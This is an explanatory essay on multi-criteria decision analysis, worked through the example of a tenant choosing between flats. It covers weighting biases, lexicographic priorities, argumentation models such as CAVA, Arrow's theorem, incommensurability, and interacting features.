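Experiments suggest that people often make the committee's mistake. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people changed their weights by less than the theory requires. They measured the change with an index that is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that their results lay between 0.17 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The bias was smaller when they inferred the weights by regression than when they asked directly for ratios of importance.

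The method used to ask people for weights makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-offs. Fischer argues that people take the range into account to the extent that the task makes them compare a difference on one feature with a difference on another.

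Later work by Gedenk and Sattler (2005), which Monat also reviews, found values from 0.07 to 0.73, again with a mean of 0.34. The evidence is mixed, though. When Goldstein (1990) asked graduate students about apartments with a wide or narrow range of rents, they adjusted their weights, although he didn't calculate whether they adjusted enough. Beattie and Baron (1991) found no adjustment in five of six experiments. The exception used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that the participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. One plausible reading is that people normally answer from a range they already have in mind, and look to the options on offer only when they have nothing else to go by.

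Monat concludes that one should work with that habit instead of against it. The agent sets the ends of each scale at levels she would call terrible and excellent, regardless of the available options, and then states how important each feature is in general. An example with three cars shows the problem this is meant to prevent. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is the best on everything except price, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the scales run from the worst car to the best, the Cavalier wins with 7 points out of 10, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3 for the Accord, because a $200 difference gets the full weight of price. (Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, but three scores of 10 at a weight of 0.1 make 3.) Even an adjustment of 0.62 on the index, as in Fischer's swing weighting,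 would leave the Cavalier ahead by 5.07 to 4.94.

In an experiment with similar cars, all 42 participants chose the Accord under Monat's method and ranked the Saturn above the Cavalier. With swing weighting, 41 still chose the Accord, but six ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn. Monat counts those six rankings as errors. But the Saturn cost $100 more for one more mile per gallon and one more point of style, and someone might prefer to keep the $100. The experiment was also designed around cases in which scales based on the options were likely to do badly.

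Wide scales stop a flat like D from changing the other flats' scores, but what a weight means still depends on the range of its scale. Monat's participants named anything from $22,000 to $60,000 as a terrible price. Two buyers might both call $18,000 excellent and give price the same weight, but one might call $22,000 terrible and the other $60,000. A dollar would then count more than ten times as much for the first buyer as for the second, although neither has said so.

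Swing weights and trade-offs also have weaknesses. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, found that people tend to pick round numbers near the one the method starts from, so their answers reflect little more than a ranking. Someone asked to start with 10 for the least important feature might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. If asked to start with 100 for the most important, the same person might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. For a tenant who ranks cost first, then travel time, floor area and quiet, flat B beats flat C by 0.54 to 0.32 with the answers that start from 10, but loses by 0.41 to 0.47 with those that start from 100.

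A similar effect can occur in the trade-off procedure. A tenant who starts at €1,500 and works downwards may stop too early, say at €1,150 instead of €1,050. Travel time then gets 0.58 times the weight of cost instead of 0.75, and a minute appears to be worth less than €12. Sun and colleagues tested for such anchoring with 336 participants and a choice of apartment, and found that it had a significant effect on the weights. Asking two sets of questions, one built around the most important feature and one around the least important, reduced the effect.

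### How weights travel through the graph

The tenant can weigh all four features at once, or she can go through the graph one value at a time, first weighing thrift, fun and comfort against one another, and then floor area against quiet within comfort. To get a feature's overall weight in the second case, she multiplies the weights along its path to the root. For quiet, this is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

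Pöyhönen points out that the weight of an upper value is by definition the sum of the weights below it. (The averaged importance in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy doesn't work this way.) Comfort's 0.3 therefore measures how much the tenant values going from 50 m² and 60 dB to 90 m² and 40 dB, not how important comfort is in life. None of the flats offers that combination.

In a graph that isn't a tree, a feature may have several paths to the root, and its weight is the sum over all of them. Suppose the tenant decides that travel time also bears on comfort, and divides comfort equally among travel time, floor area and quiet:

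weight of travel time = (1 × 0.3) through fun + (1/3 × 0.3) through comfort = 0.4

Floor area and quiet drop to 0.1 each. The totals are now 0.55 for flat A, 0.60 for flat B and 0.35 for flat C, so adding one arrow has changed her choice from A to B.

Whether she may draw the arrow depends on why she dislikes the journey. If she has counted her evenings with friends under fun and also dislikes standing on a crowded tram, she has two separate concerns, and both deserve weight. But if the journey seems uncomfortable only because it keeps her from her friends, the arrow counts the same evenings twice. To find out, she can imagine that all her friends will move in next door, whichever flat she takes. If she would still pay for a shorter journey to the centre, she has some reason to dislike the journey other than the lost evenings.

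The weights can be wrong even when the arrow is legitimate. The tenant kept comfort at 0.3 when she added travel time to it, which reduced the weights of floor area and quiet and lowered the price of a square metre from €5.63 to €3.75. If she has only noticed a further reason to want a short journey, she has no reason to care less about space. She should instead leave floor area and quiet at 0.15 each and let the weight of comfort rise. If travel time also gets 0.15 within comfort, the weights add up to 1.15, and after rescaling the totals are 0.543 for flat A, 0.565 for flat B and 0.391 for flat C. Flat B still wins, by 0.022. A minute is now worth €22.50 to her in total, and flat B beats flat A when a minute is worth more than €21.25.

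Woodward-Clyde's 1972 list of twelve features included a case of double counting. One feature, with 8% of the total weight, was the firm's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, who were all senior staff. While checking for preferential independence, the planners noticed that retained earnings already covered how attractive the investment was and that pay covered whether the staff could afford it, so they dropped the feature.

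### Splitting a branch

People often give an objective more total weight when it is divided into parts, such as comfort into space and quiet, even though the division shouldn't change what the objective is worth. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weigh three objectives described by three to six attributes in all. The objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. This *splitting bias* appeared with several methods, though somewhat less with those that derive the weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues think that spelling out the parts of an objective makes it more noticeable and easier to recall.

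The bias gives an advantage to whoever draws the graph. A landlord with large flats to let could give comfort more weight by splitting it into living room, bedroom, storage and balcony, while leaving thrift as one item. Merging items reduces their combined weight, which Marttunen and colleagues mention as a risk of shortening a long list of objectives.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the early studies drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. Averages tend towards equal weights, and this alone can look like a splitting bias. If people assigned weights at random to thrift and comfort, each would average one half. If comfort were then split into space and quiet, each of the three values would average a third, so comfort's total would rise to two thirds, even though some people would have lowered it.

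Data in Pöyhönen's dissertation show how much average weights can differ from one person's. On average, participants gave one branch of a value tree about half the weight when it was presented whole and 0.64 when it was divided into four attributes. One participant gave it almost the same weight both times, 0.77 and 0.79. Pöyhönen found that splitting also changes the weights individuals give, but for some people the weight of the divided attribute went down.

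She explains this the same way she explains the differences between methods, which is that people use numbers to express a ranking, and the weights then have to add up to 1. Methods that ask only for a ranking have this problem built in. One common formula gives two ranked items weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and three ranked items weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. A tenant who ranks thrift above comfort therefore gives comfort a weight of 0.25. If she splits comfort into space and quiet, and ranks thrift first, space second and quiet third, comfort's combined weight rises to 0.39, even though her rankings are consistent.

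Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest a way to correct for the bias. They assume that people start from equal weights and don't move far enough towards their real preferences. Suppose the thrifty tenant moves only halfway. When she weighs three values, comfort gets about 0.32, the midpoint between 1/3 and 0.3. When she weighs four features, floor area and quiet each get 0.2, the midpoint between 0.25 and 0.15, so comfort gets 0.4 in total. An analyst who knew that she moves halfway could work backwards from 0.2 to 0.15. But the analyst has to use her answers to differently structured lists to estimate how far she moves.

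A simpler precaution is to have people weigh the same values both whole and split into parts, and ask them about any discrepancy. Pöyhönen found in an experiment with small groups that knowing more about the method can reduce the bias, but she calls the result very preliminary.

### Absolute priority

All these weights allow trade-offs between values. However much thrift counts, a large enough gain in fun can make up for a slightly higher rent. People who say that money comes first usually don't mean to rule out such trade-offs. Pöyhönen imagines a job seeker whose most important goal is the highest salary, but who wouldn't take a job that pays ten Finnish marks more if it is otherwise worse than the rest.

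A tenant who did mean it would compare rents first and look at travel time only if two rents were exactly equal. This is called an *absolute* or *lexicographic* priority, the second term because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. It has no trade-off rate, since no number of minutes saved would compensate her for one extra euro of rent.

Among the three flats, ordinary weights can imitate such a priority. The smallest difference between two scores for cost is 0.5. If cost has weight w, the other features together can contribute at most 1 − w, so cost always decides when

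0.5 × w > 1 − w

which means when w is greater than 2/3. With a weight of 0.7 on cost, the flats come out in order of rent, whatever the other features are like.

The imitation fails when two rents are close. Suppose a flat becomes available for €910 that is as near the centre as B, as large as C and as quiet as A. It scores 0.983 for cost and 1 for everything else, so its total is (0.7 × 0.983) + 0.3 = 0.988. Flat A, at €900, totals less than 0.9 if travel time has more than a third of the remaining weight. The tenant who gives cost absolute priority would still choose flat A, to save €10. Cost would need a weight above 600/601, or about 0.998, to reproduce her choices for rents in whole euros.

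If rents could take any value at all between €900 and €1,500, no weight would be high enough. Nor would any other utility function do, however complicated. The economist Gérard Debreu gave this example in 1954. Her preferences are complete and transitive, which is enough for a utility function when the options are finite in number, but not here. The proof needs only two travel times, 10 and 40 minutes:

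1. Suppose a utility function exists. At every rent, the flat with the 10-minute journey must get a higher number than the flat with the 40-minute journey. Each rent therefore has its own gap between two numbers.
2. At a lower rent, even the flat with the long journey must get a higher number than any flat at a higher rent. The gaps for different rents therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, that is, a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the gaps don't overlap, each rent has a fraction that belongs to no other rent.
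4. But one can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain every point between 900 and 1,500. There are more rents than fractions, so the function can't exist.

Rents come in whole cents, so a tenant who gives cost absolute priority will never face a full continuum of rents. A weight above 60,000/60,001 on cost would reproduce all her choices in this range, leaving a total weight of less than 0.00002 for everything else she cares about.

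## Ranking values without numbers

Few people know whether thrift should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.7, but many know that it matters more to them than fun. Some decision models need only this kind of ranking. The tenant ranks the states of each feature, so that a lower rent is better than a higher one, and she ranks some of her values. The model then identifies the flats she could justify choosing. Computer scientists who build such models usually treat the choice as a debate, where each consideration is an argument for an option and some arguments defeat others.

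### Preferences that hold unless defeated

In the model of van der Weide and colleagues, a *perspective* is a complete or partial ordering of the options. Comfort, centrality, cost and the buyer's overall preference are all perspectives. One perspective influences another *positively* if options that rank higher in the first tend to rank higher in the second, and *negatively* if they tend to rank lower. For example, size influences comfort positively, while cost influences the buyer's preference negatively.

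Positive influence passes along a chain. If centrality adds to fun and fun adds to the buyer's preference, then centrality also adds to the buyer's preference. Two negative influences in a row produce a positive one. A larger discount lowers the cost of a house, and a higher cost reduces the buyer's preference for it, so a larger discount increases that preference.

The reasoning at the bottom of the graph is strict. If the buyer ranks villages above downtown for quiet, a village house is better for quiet than a downtown one, without exception. Every step further up is *defeasible*, meaning its conclusion stands until there is a good enough counterargument. Someone can attack these steps by denying a premise, arguing for the opposite conclusion, or pointing to an exception. For instance, a larger flat tends to be more comfortable, but not if the extra space is an unheated attic.

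The buyer in their example lives in a suburb and is considering a house downtown. Cost is an argument for staying, and so is comfort, because the suburb is quieter. Fun is an argument for moving. He ranks cost above fun and fun above comfort, so the argument from fun defeats the one from comfort, but the argument from cost defeats the one from fun. Since no other argument opposes the one from comfort, it becomes valid again, and he stays for both cost and comfort.

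Earlier models of this kind attached values directly to changes from one state to another. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, two computer scientists, labelled each change as promoting, demoting or not affecting a value, and the agent's ranking of values settled any conflict. Van der Weide and colleagues object that someone has to supply a label for every value and every ordered pair of states. With three values and 100 houses, that makes 3 × 100 × 100 = 30,000 labels, and the labels come without reasons that people who disagree about them could discuss. In *States, Goals and Values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon later replaced the bare labels with rules that derive them from the goals a change achieves, so that agents can dispute the rules.

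### How CAVA builds and compares arguments

An argument in CAVA consists of an option, a feature, and a path of influences from that feature to the root. One example is "rent flat A because of its monthly cost, which bears on thrift, which bears on the overall judgement". With three flats, four features, and one path from each feature to the root, there are twelve arguments. Some are poor, such as renting flat C because of its monthly cost, and the comparisons between arguments have to rule them out.

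To find out whether one argument attacks another, McKinlay and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Find a value where the two paths meet. They always meet at the root, and may meet earlier.
2. Check that the model has a perspective, or ranking, at that value.
3. Compare the items through which the two paths enter the value. If both enter through the same feature, compare its states under the two options. Otherwise, compare the features or values themselves.
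4. The attack succeeds unless the ranking favours the other argument's item. If the paths meet more than once, start at the lowest meeting point. A loss there ends the attack, even if the argument would have won further up.

An argument therefore doesn't need to outrank its opponent to attack it. If the two tie, or the ranking doesn't compare them, each attacks the other.

In CAVA, an argument is *acceptable* if it attacks every argument that attacks it. In the house-buying model, another argument can attack the attackers instead. The buyer's argument from comfort relied on this, so it would have stayed defeated in CAVA.

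An option is *credulously acceptable* if at least one acceptable argument supports it. It is *sceptically acceptable* if it can also replace the option in any acceptable argument for another option, and the resulting argument is still acceptable. McKinlay and colleagues treat credulously acceptable options as worth considering and sceptically acceptable ones as ideal.

### The sprinkler's default case

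In their sprinkler example, whether the garden gets watered bears on a value called functioning, and water use bears on conservation. By default, functioning ranks above conservation at the root. The model has four arguments:

| Argument | Option | State of the feature | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/garden | Switch on | Watered | Functioning |
| Off/garden | Stay off | Not watered | Functioning |
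| On/water | Switch on | Some water used | Conservation |
| Off/water | Stay off | No water used | Conservation |

On/garden and Off/garden meet at functioning, where a watered garden is better than a dry one, so On/garden attacks Off/garden and Off/garden can't attack back. For the same reason, Off/water defeats On/water at conservation. The two winners meet only at the root, where functioning ranks higher, so On/garden defeats Off/water as well. (By the letter of the definition, Off/garden also attacks Off/water, although both are arguments for staying off. This makes no difference here.)

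On/garden is the only acceptable argument, so switching on is both credulously and sceptically acceptable. The path also explains why the sprinkler switches on. Doing so waters the garden, which serves functioning, and functioning has priority over conservation.

Without the ranking at the root, On/garden and Off/water wouldn't attack each other, and both would be acceptable. Each option would then be credulously but not sceptically acceptable. Switching on would fail the sceptical test because it can't replace staying off in the argument from water use.

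### What a ranking at the root leaves out

How the three flats compare depends on how much the tenant ranks at the root. In each case below, she leaves floor area and noise unranked within comfort.

| Ranking at the root | Acceptable arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thrift above fun and comfort | A for cost | A is sceptically acceptable, B and C are out |
| Thrift above comfort only | A for cost, B for travel time | A and B are credulously acceptable, C is out |
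| None | A for cost and noise, B for travel time, C for floor area | All three are credulously acceptable, none sceptically |

Suppose she ranks thrift above both other values, and flat A's rent rises to €1,199 while flat B's stays at €1,200. The argument for A from cost defeats the argument for B from cost because A is still cheaper, and it defeats every other argument at the root because thrift ranks highest. She therefore has to take A, however much shorter the journey from B is. Van der Weide and colleagues acknowledge the same oddity in their own model, where a suburban house that is $1 cheaper beats one downtown, and they suggest adding distances between the states of a feature.

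This resembles the absolute priority of a tenant who uses travel time only to break ties in rent, except that CAVA doesn't let the lower-ranked value break ties. Suppose two flats both cost €900 and differ only in noise, at 40 dB and 60 dB. The two arguments from cost attack each other, so both are acceptable. The argument from noise favours the quiet flat, but the other flat's argument from cost defeats it. Both flats are therefore sceptically acceptable, and so ideal. This conflicts with *Strong Pareto*, which the philosophers Hedden and Muñoz defend. Under that principle, an option that is better on one dimension and worse on none is better overall.

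McKinlay and colleagues recommend leaving the root's ranking empty or limited, so that arguments from one value don't trivially defeat every argument from the others. But an empty ranking can rule out an option that is nearly the best on every feature. A flat E at €950, 12 minutes from the centre, with 88 m² and 42 dB, would be nearly as cheap and quiet as A, nearly as close as B and nearly as large as C. With the thrifty tenant's weights in the additive model, it would total about 0.92, against 0.625 for A. In CAVA it isn't even credulously acceptable, because on every feature some other flat does slightly better, and the argument for that flat defeats the argument for E. McKinlay and colleagues note that their definition favours options that support a value as much as possible, and they leave "good enough" options to future work.

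The house-buying model can address this with a *satisficing* goal, which counts any state that meets a threshold as satisfactory, such as a price of at most $200,000. With a threshold of €1,200, the rents of €1,199 and €1,200 would both meet the tenant's goal, and she could choose on other grounds. But a flat at €1,201 would fail it, so a €1 difference would still matter at the threshold.

CAVA allows some comparisons of amounts below the root. Within comfort, the tenant can rank "90 m²" above "40 dB", which makes C more comfortable than A. She can't do this at the root, because only values lead into it and CAVA gives them no amounts. Even within comfort, she ranks levels, and the ranking doesn't account for how much the options differ. The argument for C from its 90 m² would defeat the argument for A from its 40 dB whether C's noise level was 50 dB or 80 dB.

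The tenant could avoid all this by ranking whole combinations of states. Zurek and Mokkas (2021), in *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents*, describe a model in which a thirsty man prefers the mix of happiness and frugality he gets from a pint of lager to the mix he gets from staying thirsty. They abandoned it for numerical levels and weights because users had to declare too many orderings. If each of the tenant's four features had three possible states, there would be 81 combinations and 3,240 pairs to compare, although transitivity would settle many of the pairs. Zurek and Mokkas call it an open question whether orderings or numbers are easier to obtain.

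### Majorities that run in a circle

A tenant who doesn't want one value to decide everything might count how many values favour each flat. Suppose she judges comfort by giving floor area 0.6 and quiet 0.4, so that C scores 0.8, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0. The flats then have these orders:

- by thrift: A, B, C
- by fun: B, C, A
- by comfort: C, A, B

Flat A beats flat B on thrift and comfort, B beats C on thrift and fun, and C beats A on fun and comfort. Each flat loses to another by two values to one, so counting values doesn't produce a winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern for three voters in 1785.

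In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that individuals' preferences can run in a circle for the same reason. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time and on separate occasions. From best to worst, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth. Seventeen students (27%) chose x over y, y over z and z over x, as they would if they always chose the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. May concluded that in many economic situations no utility function can represent people's preferences, even approximately.

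The students weren't allowed to answer that they were indifferent, so some may have guessed. Someone who tosses a coin for each pair produces a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Only one of those two runs in the direction May observed, so if all 62 students had guessed, about 8 would have produced it. Guessing is unlikely to explain all 17. The other 45 students gave answers that fit a consistent ranking, so most students were apparently not counting criteria.

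*Transitive Mate Preferences* provides more recent evidence against circular preferences in the same kind of choice. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, and four models that assume transitivity all explained their choices better than four that allow circles. Repetition matters because people sometimes answer the same question differently, and a single inconsistent answer can look like a circular preference. May's experiment shows that conflicting criteria can produce circles, but not that they often do.

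### Arrow's theorem with values as voters

A rule other than counting values might avoid the circle, but it would have to break at least one of a short list of modest-looking conditions. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings meets them all when there are more than two options. He was thinking of voters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that values or other criteria can take their place.

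| Condition | What it requires for the flats |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any combination of rankings by thrift, fun and comfort |
| Ordering | The overall ranking is complete and transitive |
| Weak Pareto | A flat that is better on every value is better overall |
| No dictator | No single value settles every comparison on which it has a strict ranking |
| Independence | The overall order of two flats depends only on how each value ranks those two |

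A standard proof depends on the rankings of the flats. Suppose a rule meets every condition except perhaps the ban on dictators, and call a group of values *decisive* if the overall ranking follows the group whenever its members agree.

1. Suppose a group gets its way on A over B although all the other values oppose it. Take a case where the group's order is A, B, C, and the other values all put B above both A and C. Overall, A is above B by assumption, and B is above C because every value agrees. By transitivity, A is above C. Nothing fixed how the other values rank A against C, so by independence the group gets its way on that pair too, whatever the others' rankings. The same reasoning extends to every other pair, so the group is decisive.
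2. All the values together are decisive, by weak Pareto. Now take any decisive group with at least two members and split it in two. Let one part have the order A, B, C, the other part B, C, A, and any values outside the group C, A, B. Both parts put B above C, so B is above C overall.
3. If B is also above A overall, the part with the order B, C, A has got its way against all the other values. If not, A is at least as good as B, and so above C. The part with the order A, B, C has then got its way on A over C against all the others. Either way, by step 1, a smaller group is decisive.
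4. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single value that decides every comparison on which it isn't indifferent. That value is a dictator.

This should worry the tenant only if she needs all five conditions. Susan Hurley, a philosopher, disputed the unrestricted domain when the criteria are moral values. Unlike a voter, who can change her mind about the candidates, a value can rank given options in only one way. A rent of €1,500 will never rank above one of €900 on thrift, so a rule for these three flats need not cover that case. But similar theorems hold for a single set of rankings, as Kemp and Ng, and independently Parks, proved in 1976. Their theorems replace independence with *neutrality*, which means that if two pairs of options have the same pattern of rankings, the rule must give the same verdict on both. A difference of €1 would then have to count as much as one of €600, and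 a tenant who cares about amounts has good reason to reject that.

Limiting the domain can also prevent circles. If flat C cost €1,000 instead of €1,500, the order by thrift would be A, C, B. With the flats lined up by distance from the centre (B, C, A), one flat would then be best on each value, and the others would rank lower the further they lay from it in either direction. Such rankings are *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of single-peaked rankings, majorities never run in a circle, and the middle one of these best flats wins. Here C would beat A on fun and comfort, and B on thrift and comfort.

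The ban on dictators is less compelling for values than for voters. Letting one voter dictate the outcome is undemocratic, but a tenant who gives thrift absolute priority wrongs nobody, even if she would regret choosing a worse flat because its rent was €1 lower.

Relaxing the ordering condition to let ties be intransitive doesn't help much either. Allan Gibbard showed that this leaves only rules with an *oligarchy*, a group that decides the ranking when all its members agree and in which any member can veto the others. If thrift, fun and comfort all belong to the oligarchy, every ranking of one flat above another meets a veto, so all three flats tie.

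One way to give up independence is the Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, each flat gets 6. Suppose flat D returns to the market at €2,700, with 25 minutes' travel, 70 m² and 50 dB. First place now earns 4 points and last place 1, and C and D get 2.5 points each on fun because they tie for second place. The totals are 8 each for A and B, 8.5 for C and 5.5 for D. Adding D has put C first, even though nobody would prefer D to C.

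Scores offer another way out, because they carry more information than rankings. Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to scores and found that measuring the strength of each voter's preferences is not enough unless those strengths can be compared between voters. The same applies to values. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for thrift, fun and comfort, flats A, B and C total 0.61, 0.50 and 0.39. If fun had no common measure with the other values, the tenant could equally score it from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1. The totals would then be 0.61, 1.10 and 0.69, which would move A from first to last. The weights in an additive model prevent this by setting how much a full swing in fun counts against a full swing in thrift. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* extends Sen's point to people whose welfare has several dimensions, and finds that satisfactory rules depend on comparability across dimensions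 as well as across people.

Comparable grades can be enough, without any measure of distance. Suppose the tenant grades each flat on each value as excellent, good, acceptable or poor:

| Flat | Thrift | Fun | Comfort | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Poor | Good | Good |
| B | Acceptable | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable |
| C | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

Ranking the flats by their middle grade puts A first. This method meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, but "good" comfort must be comparable to "good" thrift. If each value has its own unrelated threshold for "good", the grades contain no more information than the rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

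Values are also hard to combine when they are measured on different types of scale. The tenant might measure rent in euros but only be able to rank the options roughly by fun. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* reports a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that seemingly plausible requirements for combining different types of scale cannot all be met at once.

### When neither flat is better

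All these rules try to produce a complete ranking. Perhaps the tenant shouldn't expect one. Suppose she knows everything about flats A and B and still judges neither better than the other. One might conclude that they are equally good, but the *small-improvement argument* suggests otherwise:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. B at €1,180 is better than B at €1,200.
3. B at €1,180 is still not better than A.
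4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than A.
5. So A and B are not equally good.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of *incommensurable* options, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. On his view, reason permits the tenant to choose either flat.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues instead that such options are comparable, but by a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. Applied to the flats, her argument starts with B at €3,000, which is clearly worse than A. The rent then falls one euro at a time. It seems incredible that a single euro could make two comparable flats incomparable, so B at €1,200 should still be comparable with A, even though it is neither better, worse nor equally good. Critics reply that the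 same kind of reasoning would show that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes the difference.

In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), John Broome suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about which option is better, just as there may be none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. His argument relies on a contested principle: if it is false that A is better than B, but not false that B is better than A, then B is better. Suppose there were a range of rents at which neither flat is better, and the range had blurred edges. Near one edge, it would be false that A is better but unclear whether B is. By the principle, B would then be better, so the edge would be sharp. Broome finds sharp edges implausible, so he prefers to explain the whole range as vagueness.

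Others doubt the premises of the small-improvement argument. Donald Regan, who believed that all values are comparable, attributed such cases to ignorance. One flat may be better without the tenant knowing which, and a €20 reduction may be too small to remove her doubt. Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza argued in 2010 that the reasons for accepting the individual premises conflict with each other, so they don't support the premises together. Both objections weaken the inference that the flats have no ranking because the tenant can't rank them, though neither shows that every pair of options has a ranking.

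Van der Weide and colleagues' perspectives can distinguish a tie from a missing comparison. CAVA's rankings permit missing comparisons, but its attack rule treats them like ties. In both cases, the arguments attack each other and survive.

### Sets of weights

A partial ordering can also come from numbers. Instead of one set of weights, the tenant accepts several, and counts one flat as better than another only if it has the higher total under all of them. Suppose she would defend either of these:

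| Weights for thrift, fun, comfort | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Flats A and B each beat C under both weightings, but neither A nor B beats the other under both. Allowing all mixtures of the two weightings wouldn't change this.

The small-improvement pattern appears without further assumptions. At €1,180, flat B totals about 0.51 and 0.66, which improves its score under both weightings but still doesn't beat A under the first. Neither flat wins at any rent for B between €1,035 and €1,620. A tie, by contrast, would occur at only one exact rent. However, the range has sharp boundaries, which Broome's argument gives some reason to distrust.

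The same method gives a milder reading of a ranking of values. When the tenant puts thrift first, then fun, then comfort, she may mean only that the swing in thrift counts at least as much as the swing in fun, and fun at least as much as comfort. Every weighting that fits this description is a mixture of three extreme ones:

| Weights for thrift, fun, comfort | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
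| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

A and B beat C in every row, so they also beat it under any mixture of the rows. The order of A and B remains undetermined, whereas CAVA would pick A. The difference is clearest when A costs €1,199 and B costs €1,200. On the original scale for rent, A then wins only if fun has a weight below about 0.006. A tenant who adds that fun should have a weight of at least 0.01 gets flat B without supplying any other numbers.

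### What the tenant should do

She should drop flat C, since every weighting she accepts ranks it below both A and B. She may then take either A or B. Sen distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, to which no other option is preferred. A and B are both maximal, but no flat is optimal, so she couldn't choose any of them if she insisted on an optimal one.

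Before she picks, she could ask whether more thought would narrow the set. Saving a minute of travel is worth €15 a month under one of her weightings and about €33 a month under the other, and after a few weeks of commuting she might be able to rule out one of those figures. If she averaged the weights instead, B would win by 0.575 to 0.525, but averaging assumes that the midpoint is closer to her values than either end, and she may have no reason to think so.

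Theorists disagree about whether a compromise option is acceptable. Suppose flat F costs €1,140, is 25 minutes from the centre, and has 70 m² of space and a noise level of 48 dB. Its totals are about 0.55 and 0.54 under the two weightings. No other flat beats it under both, so the tenant may choose it by Sen's standard. But A beats it under the first weighting, B beats it under the second, and at least one of them beats it under every mixture of the two. Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), would exclude F because he requires an option to be best under at least one permissible way of valuing the options. Sen's standard suits a tenant who wants to avoid doing badly under either weighting. If she thinks she should be able to justify her choice by some weighting in the set, Levi's fits better.

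A series of permissible choices can still leave someone worse off. Suppose the tenant is offered flat A at €880 and gives it up for B, which is permissible because neither beats the other. Later she gives up B for A at €900, which is also permissible. She now has the flat she was first offered, at €20 more a month. She can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. The drawback of this rule is that what she may choose now depends on what she has turned down before. A second tenant with the same values, who was never offered A at €880, could exchange B for A at €900 without breaking the rule.

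## When one priority depends on another or on circumstances

An additive model that gives quiet a weight of 0.15 applies that weight to every flat and at all times. Many people's priorities are less uniform. A tenant may want a balcony only if the street is quiet, or care more about noise once she takes a job with night shifts. A model of how she chooses a flat then has to include whatever her priorities depend on.

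### Features that need or replace each other

Suppose the tenant cares about two features, with scores u₁ and u₂ from 0 to 1. A simple formula that lets them interact is

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

This is the two-feature case of the multiplicative form that Keeney used for Woodward-Clyde. Each k is again her utility when its feature is at its best and the other is at its worst. The model is additive if k₁ and k₂ sum to 1.

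| k₁ and k₂ | Utility with both features half achieved | Gain from a full swing in feature 1, with feature 2 at its worst | The same gain, with feature 2 at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 each | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 each | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With 0.4 each, the features are *complements*: each counts for more when the other is present, like a garden and free evenings to sit in it. With 0.7 each, they are *substitutes*, like a gym and a park for someone who wants somewhere to exercise. In both cases, how much the first feature counts depends on the state of the second.

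The formula requires *mutual utility independence*, which means that the tenant's ranking of gambles on either feature doesn't depend on the level of the other. It follows from this condition in three steps:

1. With feature 1 at its worst, utility rises from 0 to k₂ as feature 2 improves. With feature 1 at its best, it rises from k₁ to 1. She ranks gambles on feature 2 the same way in both cases, so both rises follow the same curve, u₂. They are k₂u₂ and k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂.
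2. At any level of feature 2, improving feature 1 takes her from the first of these amounts to the second, always along the curve u₁. So U = k₂u₂ + u₁ × [k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂ − k₂u₂].
3. Multiplying out gives the formula.

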